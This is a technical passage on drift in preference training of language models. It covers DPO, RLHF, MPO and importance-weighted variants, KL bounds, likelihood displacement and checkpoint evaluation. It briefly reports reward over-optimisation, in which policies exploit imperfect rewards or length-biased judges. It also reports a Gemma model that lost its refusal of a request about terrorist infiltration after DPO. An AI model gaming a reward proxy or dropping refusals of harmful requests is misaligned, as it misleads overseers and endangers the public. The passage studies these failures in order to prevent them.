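The first inequality holds because log Z is the logarithm of an average over the reference, which is at least the average of the logarithms, E_ref[r̂]/β. The policy therefore stays in a KL ball of radius 2R′/β, and C_κ for that radius replaces C in the guarantee. The earlier example had two responses with rewards of 0 and 1, and β = 0.25. There R′ is 1, so the bound is 8 nats, while the actual KL is 1.6 nats.

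Much depends on the bounded reward. Song and colleagues concede that without it RLHF fails on the same three responses, since a reward model with an unlimited score for y₃ would move the policy there. They defend the assumption by pointing out that developers routinely clip or normalise rewards in RLHF, whereas nothing comparable limits DPO's implicit reward. (Their own remedy, HyPO, adds a KL penalty on fresh samples to the DPO loss.)

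The bound for RLHF rules out an infinite KL, but it can be too loose to prevent over-optimisation. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.05, it is 40 nats. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives a score of 1 to a response with a reference probability of one in a million, and −1 to everything else. The optimal policy for that reward writes that response almost every time, and its KL is only 13.8 nats.

### From three responses to a language model

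Since a language model assigns every response some probability, the reverse KL of a real policy is never infinite. It can still be very large, because its only upper bound is log(1/π_ref(y)) for the least likely response. This quantity is 211 nats for the 305-token response in the previous section. If the data come from such a model, global coverage also formally holds, but with a constant of at least 10^92, which makes the DPO guarantee vacuous.

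Song and colleagues give another construction, in which the reference gives every response a nonzero probability. One response has a reference probability of 1/n⁴, and the implicit reward is too high by n on that response and exact on all others, so the mean squared error under the reference is only 1/n². With n = 10, β = 1 and equal true rewards, this error is 0.01, but the policy produces the overrated response 69 per cent of the time, compared with 0.01 per cent for the reference. The reverse KL is 5.7 nats and the forward KL is 1.2 nats. Song and colleagues use the construction to show that DPO does not control the forward KL either. At β = 0.1, the forward KL would be 91 nats. A low average error on the reference's responses is therefore weak evidence about the policy, even with full support.

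A model with shared parameters may need less coverage than these results suggest. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, whose features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The true reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the data contain only y₁ and y₂. With weights of 1 and 10, the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. (The paper prints the weights in the opposite order, which would make y₁ the best response and contradict its conclusion.) The features change by the same amount from y₁ to y₂ as from y₂ to y₃, so a model that learns the reward gap of 4.5 between the first two also learns the correct gap between y₂ and y₃. With a uniform reference and β = 1, the probability of y₃ rises from 0.333 to 0.989, while the probabilities of the two stored responses, y₁ and y₂, correctly fall to 0.0001 and 0.011.

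Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses with 16 shared features, using data that covered 50 of the responses. DPO and online reinforcement learning both found the best response although it was not in the data, while the average log-probability of the preferred responses fell. When the researchers removed the shared features, DPO raised the average probability of responses outside the data whatever their reward. This is puzzling because when each response has a separate score, as in the previous section, plain gradient descent does not change the scores of unseen responses, and from a uniform reference their share of the probability can only shrink. The result probably depends on how the researchers parametrised or optimised the policy.

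A model with shared parameters can also extrapolate badly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested a small recurrent network that chose among three actions at each step. The network was first fine-tuned on one sequence, as developers do with language models, and then trained on a single preference for that sequence over another. Under DPO, IPO and SLiC, it came to assign substantial probability to sequences outside the data, while the probability of the training pair fell. In Song and colleagues' example, the true reward was linear in the model's features, which can't be assumed for a language model.

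Some newer theory measures coverage by how well the data determine the reward. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025) takes pairs of candidate reward functions and compares how much they disagree on a given response with how much they disagree across the reference policy's responses. By this standard, data can cover a response they do not contain, as with y₃ in the linear example. Covering the optimal policy alone is also enough, but only if the algorithm is pessimistic, meaning it lowers its reward estimates where the data are sparse. Ordinary DPO and RLHF do not do this, and Song and colleagues conjecture that a KL penalty is too weak a substitute.

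### When the reference policy prefers the wrong response

Poor coverage is not the only way in which DPO and RLHF have been said to diverge. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO relies on a hidden assumption about the responses in the data: the RLHF-optimal policy π* must give the preferred response in each pair a higher probability than the rejected one. The formula for the optimal policy implies that

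log(π*(y_w)/π*(y_l)) = log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)) + (r(y_w) − r(y_l))/β.

The assumption fails when the reference favours the rejected response so strongly that the reward gap can't outweigh it. For example, suppose the reference favours y_l by 20 to 1 and the reward gap is 1. The optimal policy still favours y_l by about 7 to 1 when β = 1, but it favours y_w by nearly 3 to 1 when β = 0.25.

In such cases a policy can reduce the DPO loss by preferring y_l less strongly than the reference does, while still ranking it above y_w. Yang and colleagues call these policies the "undesirable solution space" and argue that training can get stuck there because the gradient shrinks as the margin grows. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, the reference's log-ratio between the two responses had a standard deviation of 46.7. If a pair's log-ratio starts at −46.7 and β is 0.1, the gradient weight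 drops from 0.5 to 0.009 by the time the policy gives both responses equal probability.

They found that 45.5 per cent of preference pairs violated the assumption for this model. They then made the reference worse by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the data, which raised the violation rate to between 53 and 60 per cent. With these references, DPO reached length-controlled win rates of 17.2, 15.5 and 16.0 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.6, 27.4 and 24.3 per cent for their own method, CPO, which adds a margin to the DPO loss.

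The theorem built on this assumption is weaker than the experiments. According to the theorem, DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective if and only if the assumption is true of every pair, although the paper acknowledges in an appendix that DPO's algebra works either way. The "only if" half of the proof treats y_w as the winner every time raters compare the pair. Widening the margin then always lowers the DPO loss, however good the reference is, and the proof never uses the violated condition. This is the overfitting to one-sided preferences described in the previous section. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry probabilities, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum for the pair, even where both rank it incorrectly.

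The 45.5 per cent figure also needs careful interpretation because it compares the probabilities of whole responses. These shrink with every additional token, so a preferred response may count as a violation largely because it is longer. The average reward gap was only 0.02. Under Bradley–Terry, that would mean raters choose the better response 50.5 per cent of the time, so the reward scores were probably on a different scale.

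A falling DPO loss means the policy is improving relative to the reference, but if the reference is bad, the policy can still prefer the wrong response. In that case, the KL penalty is too strong and keeps the policy too close to the reference. A larger β, the usual remedy for drift, would make this worse.

### Estimating the reverse KL from fresh samples

The most direct measure of drift is the reverse KL. We can estimate it by sampling one response from the trained policy for each of a set of prompts outside the training set, then averaging log π_θ(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over the responses. This estimate is unbiased if the responses are sampled at temperature 1 without discarding unlikely tokens, because other decoding settings amount to a different policy. If the log-ratios have a standard deviation of 20 nats, 400 responses give a standard error of 1 nat.

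Song and colleagues measured the reverse KL after one pass of DPO over a dataset of Reddit summaries. It was 44.9 nats for a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 69.0 nats for one with 2.8 billion. The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the larger model's KL was at least 1.3 nats per token. This means that, on a geometric average, the model gave the tokens it wrote nearly four times the probability that the reference gave them. Longer responses tend to have a larger total KL, so comparisons between models or tasks should also include the KL per token.

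A large KL does not by itself indicate a bad policy. The 2.8-billion-parameter model had moved further from its reference than the smaller one, yet its win rate was slightly higher, at 44.4 per cent against 42.2. A policy with a small KL can also have serious failures. If it gives a harmful answer once in a thousand responses and the reference does so once in a billion, the difference adds only about 0.014 nats to the KL, and a sample of 400 responses would probably contain no harmful answers.

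The same samples give a rough check on coverage. The largest ratio π_θ/π_ref among them is a lower bound on the constant in the coverage condition, although the true maximum can't be determined. This tests the coverage of the reference model, not of the stored pairs. If the models that generated the pairs are available, scoring the samples under them also shows whether the policy now generates responses that those models would almost never have produced. The effective sample size of the importance weights is a related diagnostic for stored responses.

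### Tracking preferred and rejected responses separately

Training software often reports the margin between preferred and rejected responses. This margin can grow because the preferred response's log-probability rises or because the rejected response's falls faster. Plotting the two log-probabilities separately, on held-out pairs and relative to the reference model, shows which happened. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) defines likelihood displacement as an improvement in the margin while the preferred response becomes less likely. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes a more extreme form, in which DPO drives the probabilities of both responses to zero.

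Displacement can set in late in training. *ACPO* (2026) tracked β times each log-ratio while training models that handle images and text. Under DPO, the value for preferred responses rose at first and then declined markedly after step 1,000, while the value for rejected responses also fell. A developer who checked only the early steps would have missed the decline in the preferred responses' value.

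Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, took single training steps to investigate why preferred responses can become less likely. A step on one preference pair raised the probability of the preferred response and of a response similar in meaning, lowered that of the rejected response, and hardly changed unrelated responses. A step on the whole dataset made many preferred responses less likely. Their theory, which treats responses as independent, predicts that a response gains probability if it wins more of its comparisons than the model expects. A preferred response that occurs in just one pair has won all its comparisons, so it should always gain. Kim and colleagues therefore attribute the falls partly to other pairs with related content, which affect the response through the shared weights.

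Displacement is worst when the preferred and rejected responses resemble each other, according to *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), and it can move probability to responses with the opposite meaning. This happened when models were trained to refuse unsafe requests. If both responses in a pair are refusals, lowering the probability of one can make refusals in general less likely. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* recounts a case in which Gemma-2B-it at first refused to explain how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency, but complied after DPO. *Unintentional Unalignment* introduces a similarity score based on the model's internal representations, and removing the pairs with high scores prevented the failure.

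*Stable Preference Optimization* cites an analysis of DPO's gradient by Feng and colleagues, who found that the outcome of training depends heavily on the earlier fine-tuning. They also found that the gradient pushes down the probability of rejected responses more strongly than it pushes up the probability of preferred ones.

Even so, the policy can improve while both log-probabilities fall. As the previous section explained, some fall is unavoidable if the preferred responses are typical of the reference. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates on the Reddit summaries first rose and then declined as the preferred responses became less likely. They concluded that some decline in likelihood is necessary for improvement under the usual training procedure. In Song and colleagues' linear example, the policy improved because the lost probability went to a better response outside the data.

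The two curves cannot show where the probability went. In the four-response example, if A falls to 0.08 and B to 0.02, the curves are the same whether the policy gives a probability of 0.85 to C or to D. The reverse KL differs, at 1.3 nats if C gets it and 2.2 if D does, but it measures only how unusual each response was under the reference, so someone has to read the response to learn whether it is a good answer.

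### Evaluating intermediate checkpoints

Over-optimisation has a characteristic curve, which researchers first measured carefully in RLHF. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a fixed "gold-standard" reward model stand in for human judgement. They trained other reward models on its labels and observed how the gold score changed as the policy optimised against these imitations. For reinforcement learning the score followed the curve

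R(d) = d·(a − b·log d), where d = √KL(π_θ‖π_ref),

and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The score rises at first and peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), after which further movement from the reference does harm.

Direct preference training has no separate reward model to exploit, but in 2024 Rafailov and colleagues found that its performance peaks in the same way. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Gao and colleagues' curve fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL. A quadratic in d fitted about as well as Gao and colleagues' curve, so the exact formula matters less than the existence of a peak.

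With small values of β, which allow a large KL, the models often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse as the KL kept growing. The smallest model reached much higher KL values and began to get worse almost immediately. IPO generally ended with a lower KL than DPO or SLiC at the same β, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no over-optimisation. All of these models are small by present standards, and the researchers lacked the computing power to test larger ones.

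The usual training statistics did not show when win rate began to fall. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between win rate and how accurately the implicit reward ranked preference pairs. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. Training loss was no better a guide to win rate. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss, as one might in ordinary supervised learning, can therefore select a model well past its peak win rate.

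It is safer to save several checkpoints during the first pass, including some in its first quarter, and generate responses from each to the same held-out prompts. Comparing response quality with the reverse KL at each checkpoint then distinguishes useful movement from over-optimisation. A growing KL is no reason to stop if quality is still rising, but if quality is falling as the KL grows, an earlier checkpoint or a larger β is worth trying.

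The judge is a possible weak point in this procedure, because direct preference training can exploit a preference for long answers, and a judge who shares that preference will miss the decline. Rafailov and colleagues found that the implicit reward tracked length most closely in the weaker models. Adding a length penalty changed the relation between KL and win rate but did not remove the over-optimisation, so length is not the only thing to check. An average win rate can also hide a failure on a few prompts. Gemma's lost refusals would hardly affect a score for summarisation or general helpfulness, so the held-out prompts should include unsafe requests and other cases where the reference model already behaved well.

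## Adding a penalty computed on the reference model's training data

When these checks reveal drift, one way to correct it is to make the loss also depend on responses outside the preference pairs. The reference model's training data are a convenient source because they already exist and remain usable however far the policy moves. Jiang and colleagues use this idea in Maximum Preference Optimization (MPO). Its loss combines a preference term, which they derive by importance sampling, with a penalty computed on the reference model's training data. The importance sampling changes very little, so the penalty is the more important part.

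### The preference term

MPO treats each stored pair as a small decision problem. The prompt and the two responses form the state, and the two possible actions are the two ways of ranking the responses. The policy's probability of ranking the preferred response first is that response's share of the pair's combined probability:

q = π_θ(y_w|x) / (π_θ(y_w|x) + π_θ(y_l|x)) = σ(log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x)).

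The reward is 1 for the ordering the rater chose and 0 for the other. Training maximises the expected reward R.

Write q(a) for the policy's probability of an ordering a, and r(a) for its reward. The standard policy-gradient formula averages r(a)·∇log q(a) over orderings drawn from the policy. In the stored data, however, every pair supplies both orderings, since a reward of 1 for one implies 0 for the other. Jiang and colleagues therefore treat the data as coming from a behaviour policy that chooses each ordering with probability ½. The importance weight is q(a)/½ = 2q(a), and so

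∇R = E_{a∼½}[2q(a)·r(a)·∇log q(a)] = Σ_a r(a)·q(a)·∇log q(a) = Σ_a r(a)·∇q(a).

Only the recorded winner has a reward of 1, so each pair contributes ∇q, the gradient of the winner's share. Computing this gradient doesn't require sampling responses from the trained policy.

The weight 2q(a) never exceeds 2, which avoids the huge weights that can ruin importance sampling. But it corrects only the choice between two orderings. The responses still come from μ, and the formula does not reweight them towards what the trained policy would generate. Importance sampling is also unnecessary here. There are only two actions, each with a known reward, so writing R as a sum over them and differentiating it directly gives the same gradient.

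The preference term also contains no π_ref. Because q depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, multiplying both by the same factor leaves q unchanged, as in DPO. With one-sided labels, q keeps rising until the rejected response has zero probability, so only the penalty can restrain the policy.

### The vanishing gradient and the two-stage schedule

Written out, the gradient for one pair is

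∇q = q(1 − q)·∇(log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x)).

The factor q(1 − q) is close to zero when the policy strongly favours either response. That is harmless if it favours the right one, but the pairs with the largest ranking errors also contribute almost nothing. If the rejected response's log-probability is 10 nats higher than the preferred one's, the factor is about 0.00005. Gaps of that size are common between whole responses, as with the Llama model in the previous section.

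Jiang and colleagues found that MPO converged more slowly than DPO, and they fixed this by dropping the factor q from the gradient's weight. The remaining weight, 1 − q, is close to 1 for badly ranked pairs. The resulting gradient is that of −log q, which is the DPO loss with β = 1 and the reference policy removed.

The two losses have different optima when raters disagree. If 80 per cent of raters prefer a response, the expected reward is 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1, whereas the log loss is lowest at q = 0.8. The schedule therefore begins with the log loss, for speed, and switches to the original objective after a set number of steps. (The printed algorithm seems to have the condition reversed.) Whether the switch improves the policy is debatable, since the policy goes from matching the split among raters to always choosing the majority's preference.

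### Replacing the reverse KL

Jiang and colleagues start from an objective with the usual reverse KL penalty, plus an optional term for the likelihood of pretraining text, which some versions of RLHF also include. Estimating the reverse KL would require fresh samples. They replace it with the negative log-likelihood of D_ref, the prompts and responses that trained the reference model. For pairs written with the winner first, the full loss is

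−E[q] − β·E_{D_ref}[log π_θ(y|x)] − γ·E_{pretrain}[log π_θ(x)].

Training then needs neither a reward model nor a copy of π_ref in memory.

The replacement also reverses the direction of the KL divergence. By definition,

KL(π_ref‖π_θ) = E_ref[log π_ref(y|x)] − E_ref[log π_θ(y|x)],

and the first term does not depend on π_θ. Minimising the negative log-likelihood of responses from π_ref therefore minimises the forward KL. Shan, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies*, took the same step for policies that control simulated robots. They justify using the dataset in place of samples from π_ref on the grounds that π_ref closely approximates the policy behind the data. If it does not, the penalty pulls the trained policy past π_ref towards the data.

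In the four-response example, the forward KL is 0.18 nats for the policy that only moves probability from B to A and 1.87 nats for the one that favours D, whereas DPO and IPO gave the two policies equal losses. The complete MPO objective can be solved exactly here if raters always prefer A and the penalty uses the true reference probabilities. For any positive β, C and D keep their reference probabilities of 0.15 and 0.05, and A and B share the remaining 0.80. B always keeps some probability because the reference data contain it, and β only affects how A and B divide the 0.80. With β = 1, A gets 0.59 and B gets 0.21, and with β = 0.1, A gets 0.77 and B gets 0.03.

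A real dataset has perhaps one reference response per prompt, and the negative log-likelihood is then lowest when the model gives that response all the probability. How well the penalty protects the many other responses depends on how the model generalises. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the model may overfit the reference data when trained on it again.

### What the forward KL misses

As the first section explained, forward KL penalises new behaviour only weakly. Suppose a policy moves a fraction ε of the probability of every reference response to a response that π_ref never produces. The reverse KL is infinite, but the forward KL is only −log(1 − ε), however bad the new response is. This is 0.01 nats for ε = 0.01 and 0.69 nats for ε = 0.5.

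The difference remains large when the new response is merely very unlikely. If π_ref gives it a probability of one in a billion and the policy gives it 1 per cent, the reverse KL is 0.15 nats and the forward KL is still 0.01. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) describes a related problem, which is that a policy fitted by forward KL tends to cover its whole target and so often leaves noticeable probability on poor responses. Even with a penalty on reference data, the reverse KL therefore still needs to be measured on fresh samples.

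MPO uses forward KL to pull the model towards the old distribution. Some results that seem to count against forward KL come from using it to pull a model towards a new task's distribution instead. For example, *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found more forgetting when a model learned a new task this way than when it learned by reverse KL.

### The Mistral-7B experiments

Jiang and colleagues tested MPO on Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on HellaSwag, a dataset for choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, and MetaMathQA, a collection of maths problems, then trained it for one pass on Anthropic-HH, the chatbot preferences mentioned earlier. Those preferences have little to do with HellaSwag or maths, so lower accuracy on either indicates forgetting. They are more closely related to TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

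| Fine-tuning data | Benchmark | After fine-tuning | DPO | IPO | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | HellaSwag | 0.841 | 0.801 | 0.817 | 0.861 |
| MetaMathQA | GSM8K (school maths) | 0.648 | 0.589 | 0.585 | 0.671 |
| MetaMathQA | MATH (competition maths) | 0.170 | 0.129 | 0.122 | 0.160 |
| MetaMathQA | TruthfulQA, first score | 0.312 | 0.351 | 0.327 | 0.342 |
| MetaMathQA | TruthfulQA, second score | 0.452 | 0.491 | 0.462 | 0.485 |

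DPO and IPO both lost about six points on GSM8K and four or five on MATH. MPO lost one point on MATH, gained two on GSM8K, and kept most of DPO's improvement on TruthfulQA.

However, the comparison favours MPO because only MPO continued training on the fine-tuning data. HellaSwag accuracy rose by two points, or about 200 of some 10,000 questions, which is too many to be sampling error. The model was evidently still learning the task, since a penalty that only held it near π_ref would have left the score unchanged.

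Jiang and colleagues did not test DPO with the same rehearsal data, which would have been a fairer comparison. Their other experiment suggests that adding this data to DPO would close much of the gap. They fine-tuned on the preferred responses from Anthropic-HH and then trained on its preference pairs. MPO and DPO both averaged 0.620 across 14 benchmarks, compared with 0.591 for IPO and 0.583 before preference training. MPO's preference term showed no advantage over DPO's, so the rehearsal is probably why MPO had better maths scores.

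The results also do not show that MPO repaired the KL penalty. The paper reports no KL divergence in either direction, and the forgetting occurred on prompts unlike those in the preference data. Even in RLHF, the penalty averages over the prompts used in preference training, so it would not directly measure worse answers to maths problems if those prompts included none. The maths scores therefore provide little evidence of whether the model drifted towards unseen responses to the preference prompts, as happened with response D.

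### Other evidence on rehearsal

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, come closest to making the missing comparison. They combined DPO on preference pairs with a supervised loss on a separate dataset, keeping π_ref in the DPO loss. With Llama-3-8B, training on both together beat training on one after the other by up to 3 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and raised the win rate by up to 31 per cent. Rehearsal therefore seems to help DPO too. They also proved that, on some datasets, running DPO before supervised fine-tuning keeps the combined loss well above its minimum however long each stage lasts. Forgetting can therefore be unavoidable when the stages run in sequence, but the proof doesn't establish how often this happens.

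The form of the penalty matters if the rehearsal data did not come from π_ref. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on Verilog, a language for describing hardware. Because the model's pretraining data are not public, they tried text from another model's pretraining corpus and, separately, text that Llama generated from only a start-of-document marker. A negative log-likelihood penalty on the other model's corpus caused more forgetting than no penalty. A KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting with either dataset.

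This KL penalty compares the reference model's full next-token distribution with the trained policy's at each position in a text, which can come from any source. The penalty is zero when the two distributions match, so minimising it keeps the policy's predictions close to the reference's, whereas minimising the negative log-likelihood trains the policy to predict the text itself. On text sampled from the reference model, the two penalties have the same gradient on average, but the KL penalty's gradient is less noisy because it uses the reference's probabilities for all possible next tokens instead of only the sampled token.

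Marek and colleagues studied supervised fine-tuning, so their results carry over to preference training only by analogy. They also found that a 6-million-parameter model trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter had too little spare capacity to learn Spanish without getting worse at English, whatever the strength of the penalty. This limit would probably apply to preference training too.

Rehearsal has also done well against KL penalties in reinforcement learning, although with different data. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) compared a KL penalty towards a fixed reference with replaying successful responses from earlier in training. On maths, the penalty restricted improvement and still allowed more lasting forgetting than replay did. On coding, where the starting model could already solve nearly every problem within 64 attempts, a stronger penalty preserved that ability but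 again restricted improvement. A fixed reference cannot protect skills that the model acquired after diverging from it, and neither can the reference model's training data.

### DPO with a supervised loss on preferred responses

The most common variant in practice keeps the DPO loss and adds the negative log-likelihood of the preferred responses in the same pairs:

DPO loss − α·E[log π_θ(y_w|x)].

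This approach needs no extra data. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) adds a supervised loss during DPO to reduce forgetting in reasoning models. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a version called Mixed Preference Optimization. It is also abbreviated to MPO but is unrelated to Jiang and colleagues' method.

In *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) derived such a loss from a pessimistic form of RLHF. The policy trains against a reward function chosen to fit the preferences while giving the policy as little reward as possible relative to a baseline distribution. Under certain conditions, this is equivalent to DPO plus imitation of the baseline. The data must cover the baseline, and Liu, Lu and colleagues used the preferred responses as the baseline. They called the resulting method regularized preference optimization (RPO). A later section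 discusses the limits of the method's theoretical guarantee.

Their example shows how this differs from a KL penalty. The reference gives responses a, b and c probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the only stored pair prefers a to b. DPO can return the policy (0.5, 0, 0.5), which produces the worst response, c, half the time. RPO returns (1, 0, 0). The reverse KLs of these policies are 0.86 and 0.80 nats respectively, so RPO's policy is almost as far from the reference, but it never produces c. The forward KL from π_ref is infinite for both, because both give b zero probability. A supervised loss on preferred responses makes those responses more likely, but it does not preserve the reference model's variety.

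Liu and colleagues measured modest gains when they trained two 7-billion-parameter models. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate for one model was 23.3 per cent with RPO and 21.2 with DPO. For the other, it was 15.5 with RPO and 15.4 with DPO. The clearest benefit was on GSM8K, where a version of RPO that averaged the supervised loss per token scored 49.9 per cent, compared with 45.3 for DPO and 45.4 for the reference model. The preferred responses also stayed considerably more likely than under DPO, but the extra term directly rewards this.

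Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, tried penalty weights of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on a Llama-3-8B model. The best, 0.03, raised the length-controlled win rate from 24.3 to 26.1 per cent and left the raw win rate at 21.9 per cent. They chose this weight by its score on AlpacaEval 2, the same benchmark they use to report the gain, so the improvement may be overstated. Their own method, which ignores the reference model where it favours the rejected response, reached 28.8 per cent.

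According to *Rethinking DPO*, weighting the supervised loss heavily enough to correct DPO's falling probabilities also makes it dominate the update. Training then mostly imitates the preferred responses, with a greater risk of overfitting. At a weight of 10, the loss took on an extreme shape.

### Choosing the data and the weight

The best data for the penalty depend on the problem it is meant to fix. If the policy drifts on the preference prompts, the most direct remedy is to sample responses to those prompts from π_ref once, before training, and reuse them throughout. If the policy forgets other skills, the penalty needs prompts that exercise those skills, and the fine-tuning data are a natural choice. Preferred responses are suitable when the aim is to stop good answers from losing probability.

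The penalty can also be limited to prompts that the reference model already handles well. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Choice of Divergence*, using reinforcement learning on maths and database queries. They sampled several answers to each prompt from the reference model and applied a forward KL penalty only where nearly all were correct, leaving the model free to explore on harder prompts. The resulting models were more accurate than those trained with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, on both single and repeated attempts. Models trained with reverse KL or no penalty could solve only about 85 per cent of the problems they had solved before training.

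For responses sampled from π_ref, the penalty can be either negative log-likelihood or a token-level KL, though the KL gives less noisy gradients. For text from other sources, the results of Marek and colleagues favour the KL. The KL requires the reference model's predictions as well as the text, but the predictions can be computed in advance. For example, *CFA* (2026), a method for models that handle images and text, runs the reference model once on a fixed set of inputs and stores its outputs.

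Published weights are hard to reuse because papers scale the loss differently. For a response of 305 tokens, a weight of 0.03 on the average loss per token is equivalent to a weight of about 0.0001 on the total loss. Liu and colleagues set their coefficient η to 0.005 in one experiment, where their formula also multiplies it by β. In the version that averages the loss per token, they used a weight of 0.2.

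Yuan and colleagues set the upper end of their range at 0.5, where the supervised term was about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training. This bound is convenient for a first search, but two loss terms of similar size can affect training by different amounts. At the start of training, the expected negative log-likelihood on π_ref's own samples equals the entropy of π_ref, which may be large, but its average gradient is zero. Comparing the sizes of the two gradients after some training is more informative.

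Developers can start with no penalty and then try several weights, each about three times the last. For each run, they should record response quality on held-out preference prompts, accuracy on the skills they want to keep, and the reverse KL on fresh samples. The smallest weight that reduces forgetting and drift to an acceptable level is usually best, since a larger one makes the model learn less from the preference data.

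It is also useful to compute the average of log π_ref − log π_θ over the rehearsal responses. If they are samples from π_ref, this average estimates the forward KL, which cannot be negative. If it is clearly negative on the responses used in training but positive on held-out samples from π_ref, the policy is memorising the training responses. More varied responses or fewer passes over them would then help more than a larger penalty weight.

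Computing both losses in the same step takes more memory, so Fernando and colleagues randomly choose either a batch of preference pairs or a batch of supervised data at each step. The probability of choosing pairs replaces the weight, and on average the updates follow the combined loss. DPO with the same rehearsal batches is the right baseline for any new preference loss, because it separates the effect of the loss from that of the extra data.

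## Reweighting stored pairs by importance sampling

Importance sampling keeps the reverse KL and changes only how much each stored pair counts, whereas rehearsal adds data and, in MPO, also replaces the reverse KL with the forward KL. Nguyen and colleagues proposed multiplying each pair's loss by a weight, so that the pairs count as if the trained policy had generated them. IS-DPO applies this weighting to the DPO loss and IS-IPO to the IPO loss.

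### The weighted loss

If the reference policy wrote both responses in a pair independently, the importance weight of the pair is

W = (π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) · (π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)).

IS-DPO minimises the average of −W·log σ(βρ). DPO already computes both ratios, so the weight W adds almost no computation. At the start of training π_θ equals π_ref, so every weight is 1 and the first step is the same as in DPO.

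The margin ρ in the DPO loss is the difference between the two log-ratios, and log W is their sum. If training makes both responses less likely by the same factor M, the weight W falls by a factor of M², but the margin and the DPO loss stay the same.

W can also become very large, and a few pairs would then dominate each update. Nguyen and colleagues therefore cap it, replacing W with min(W, ε). The formula in their first preprint has max instead of min, which would raise small weights and leave large ones unchanged. Min is the right reading because the preprint's text describes a cap, and the abstract of the published version describes clipping the ratio "to a maximum value". Swaminathan and Joachims, in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, give the same formula for learning from the logs of an earlier system, and note that a lower cap reduces variance but increases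 bias.

### Why the weights recover the KL gradient

With W held constant during differentiation, the gradient of the weighted offline penalty is

E_ref[W·∇½ρ²] = E_θ[∇½ρ²] = 2·∇KL(π_θ‖π_ref),

where E_θ is an average over pairs from the trained policy. The first step uses the weight to turn an average over pairs from π_ref into an average over pairs from π_θ, which is valid when the two policies have equal supports. The second step is the earlier result that, on the policy's own responses, the offline penalty has twice the KL gradient.

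Nguyen and colleagues state the theorem without the factor of 2, because the last step of their proof counts only one of two equal terms.

The result applies to the whole penalty in IS-IPO, where the penalty is proportional to ρ². In IS-DPO, the penalty's gradient levels off once margins are wide, so even with perfect weights it would regularise the policy less strongly than the KL does.

The weights also change the preference term. IPO rewards a response for being preferred to responses from the data distribution. IS-IPO also weights these comparison responses, so they count as responses from the current policy. A similar calculation shows that an exact IS-IPO step increases an objective equal to the policy's win rate against a frozen copy of itself minus τ times the reverse KL. This objective is reasonable, but its optimum can differ from IPO's.

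The four-action test described earlier illustrates the identity. Without weights, the penalty's gradient could oppose the KL gradient at small β. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the importance ratio keeps the regularisation effective even when the policy is far from the reference. This must be true when the averages are exact, because the reference gives all four actions positive probability.

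The test provides less evidence about noise. At β = 1, pairs drawn from the reference would have an effective sample size of about 80 per cent of their number after weighting. At β = 0.05 this would fall to about 1 per cent, because the policy almost always chooses an action that the reference chooses a tenth of the time.

### What goes wrong if the weight is differentiated

In code, holding W constant means stopping the gradient from flowing through it. Otherwise, each pair's gradient gains an extra term, W·L·(s(y_w) + s(y_l)), where s is again the gradient of a response's log-probability and L is the pair's DPO or IPO loss. L is never negative, so gradient descent on this term lowers the probability of both responses, most strongly for pairs with a high loss. The weighted loss then falls towards zero because W does, so likelihood displacement becomes a way of minimising the loss.

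Swaminathan and Joachims call this kind of failure "propensity overfitting". They studied systems such as advertisement placement, where a log records what the system did and how well it worked. If every loss is positive, a new policy can get an estimated loss of zero by avoiding every action in the log. In one of their examples, the estimate cannot distinguish such a policy from the best possible one. Shifting the losses to make them negative instead favours policies that copy the log. They found the effect in every dataset they examined.

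More data would not solve this for the KL penalty. With unlimited pairs from π_ref, the weighted offline penalty equals the variance of the log-ratio over the policy's own responses. The penalty is therefore zero for a policy that always produces the same response, however unlikely that response is under π_ref.

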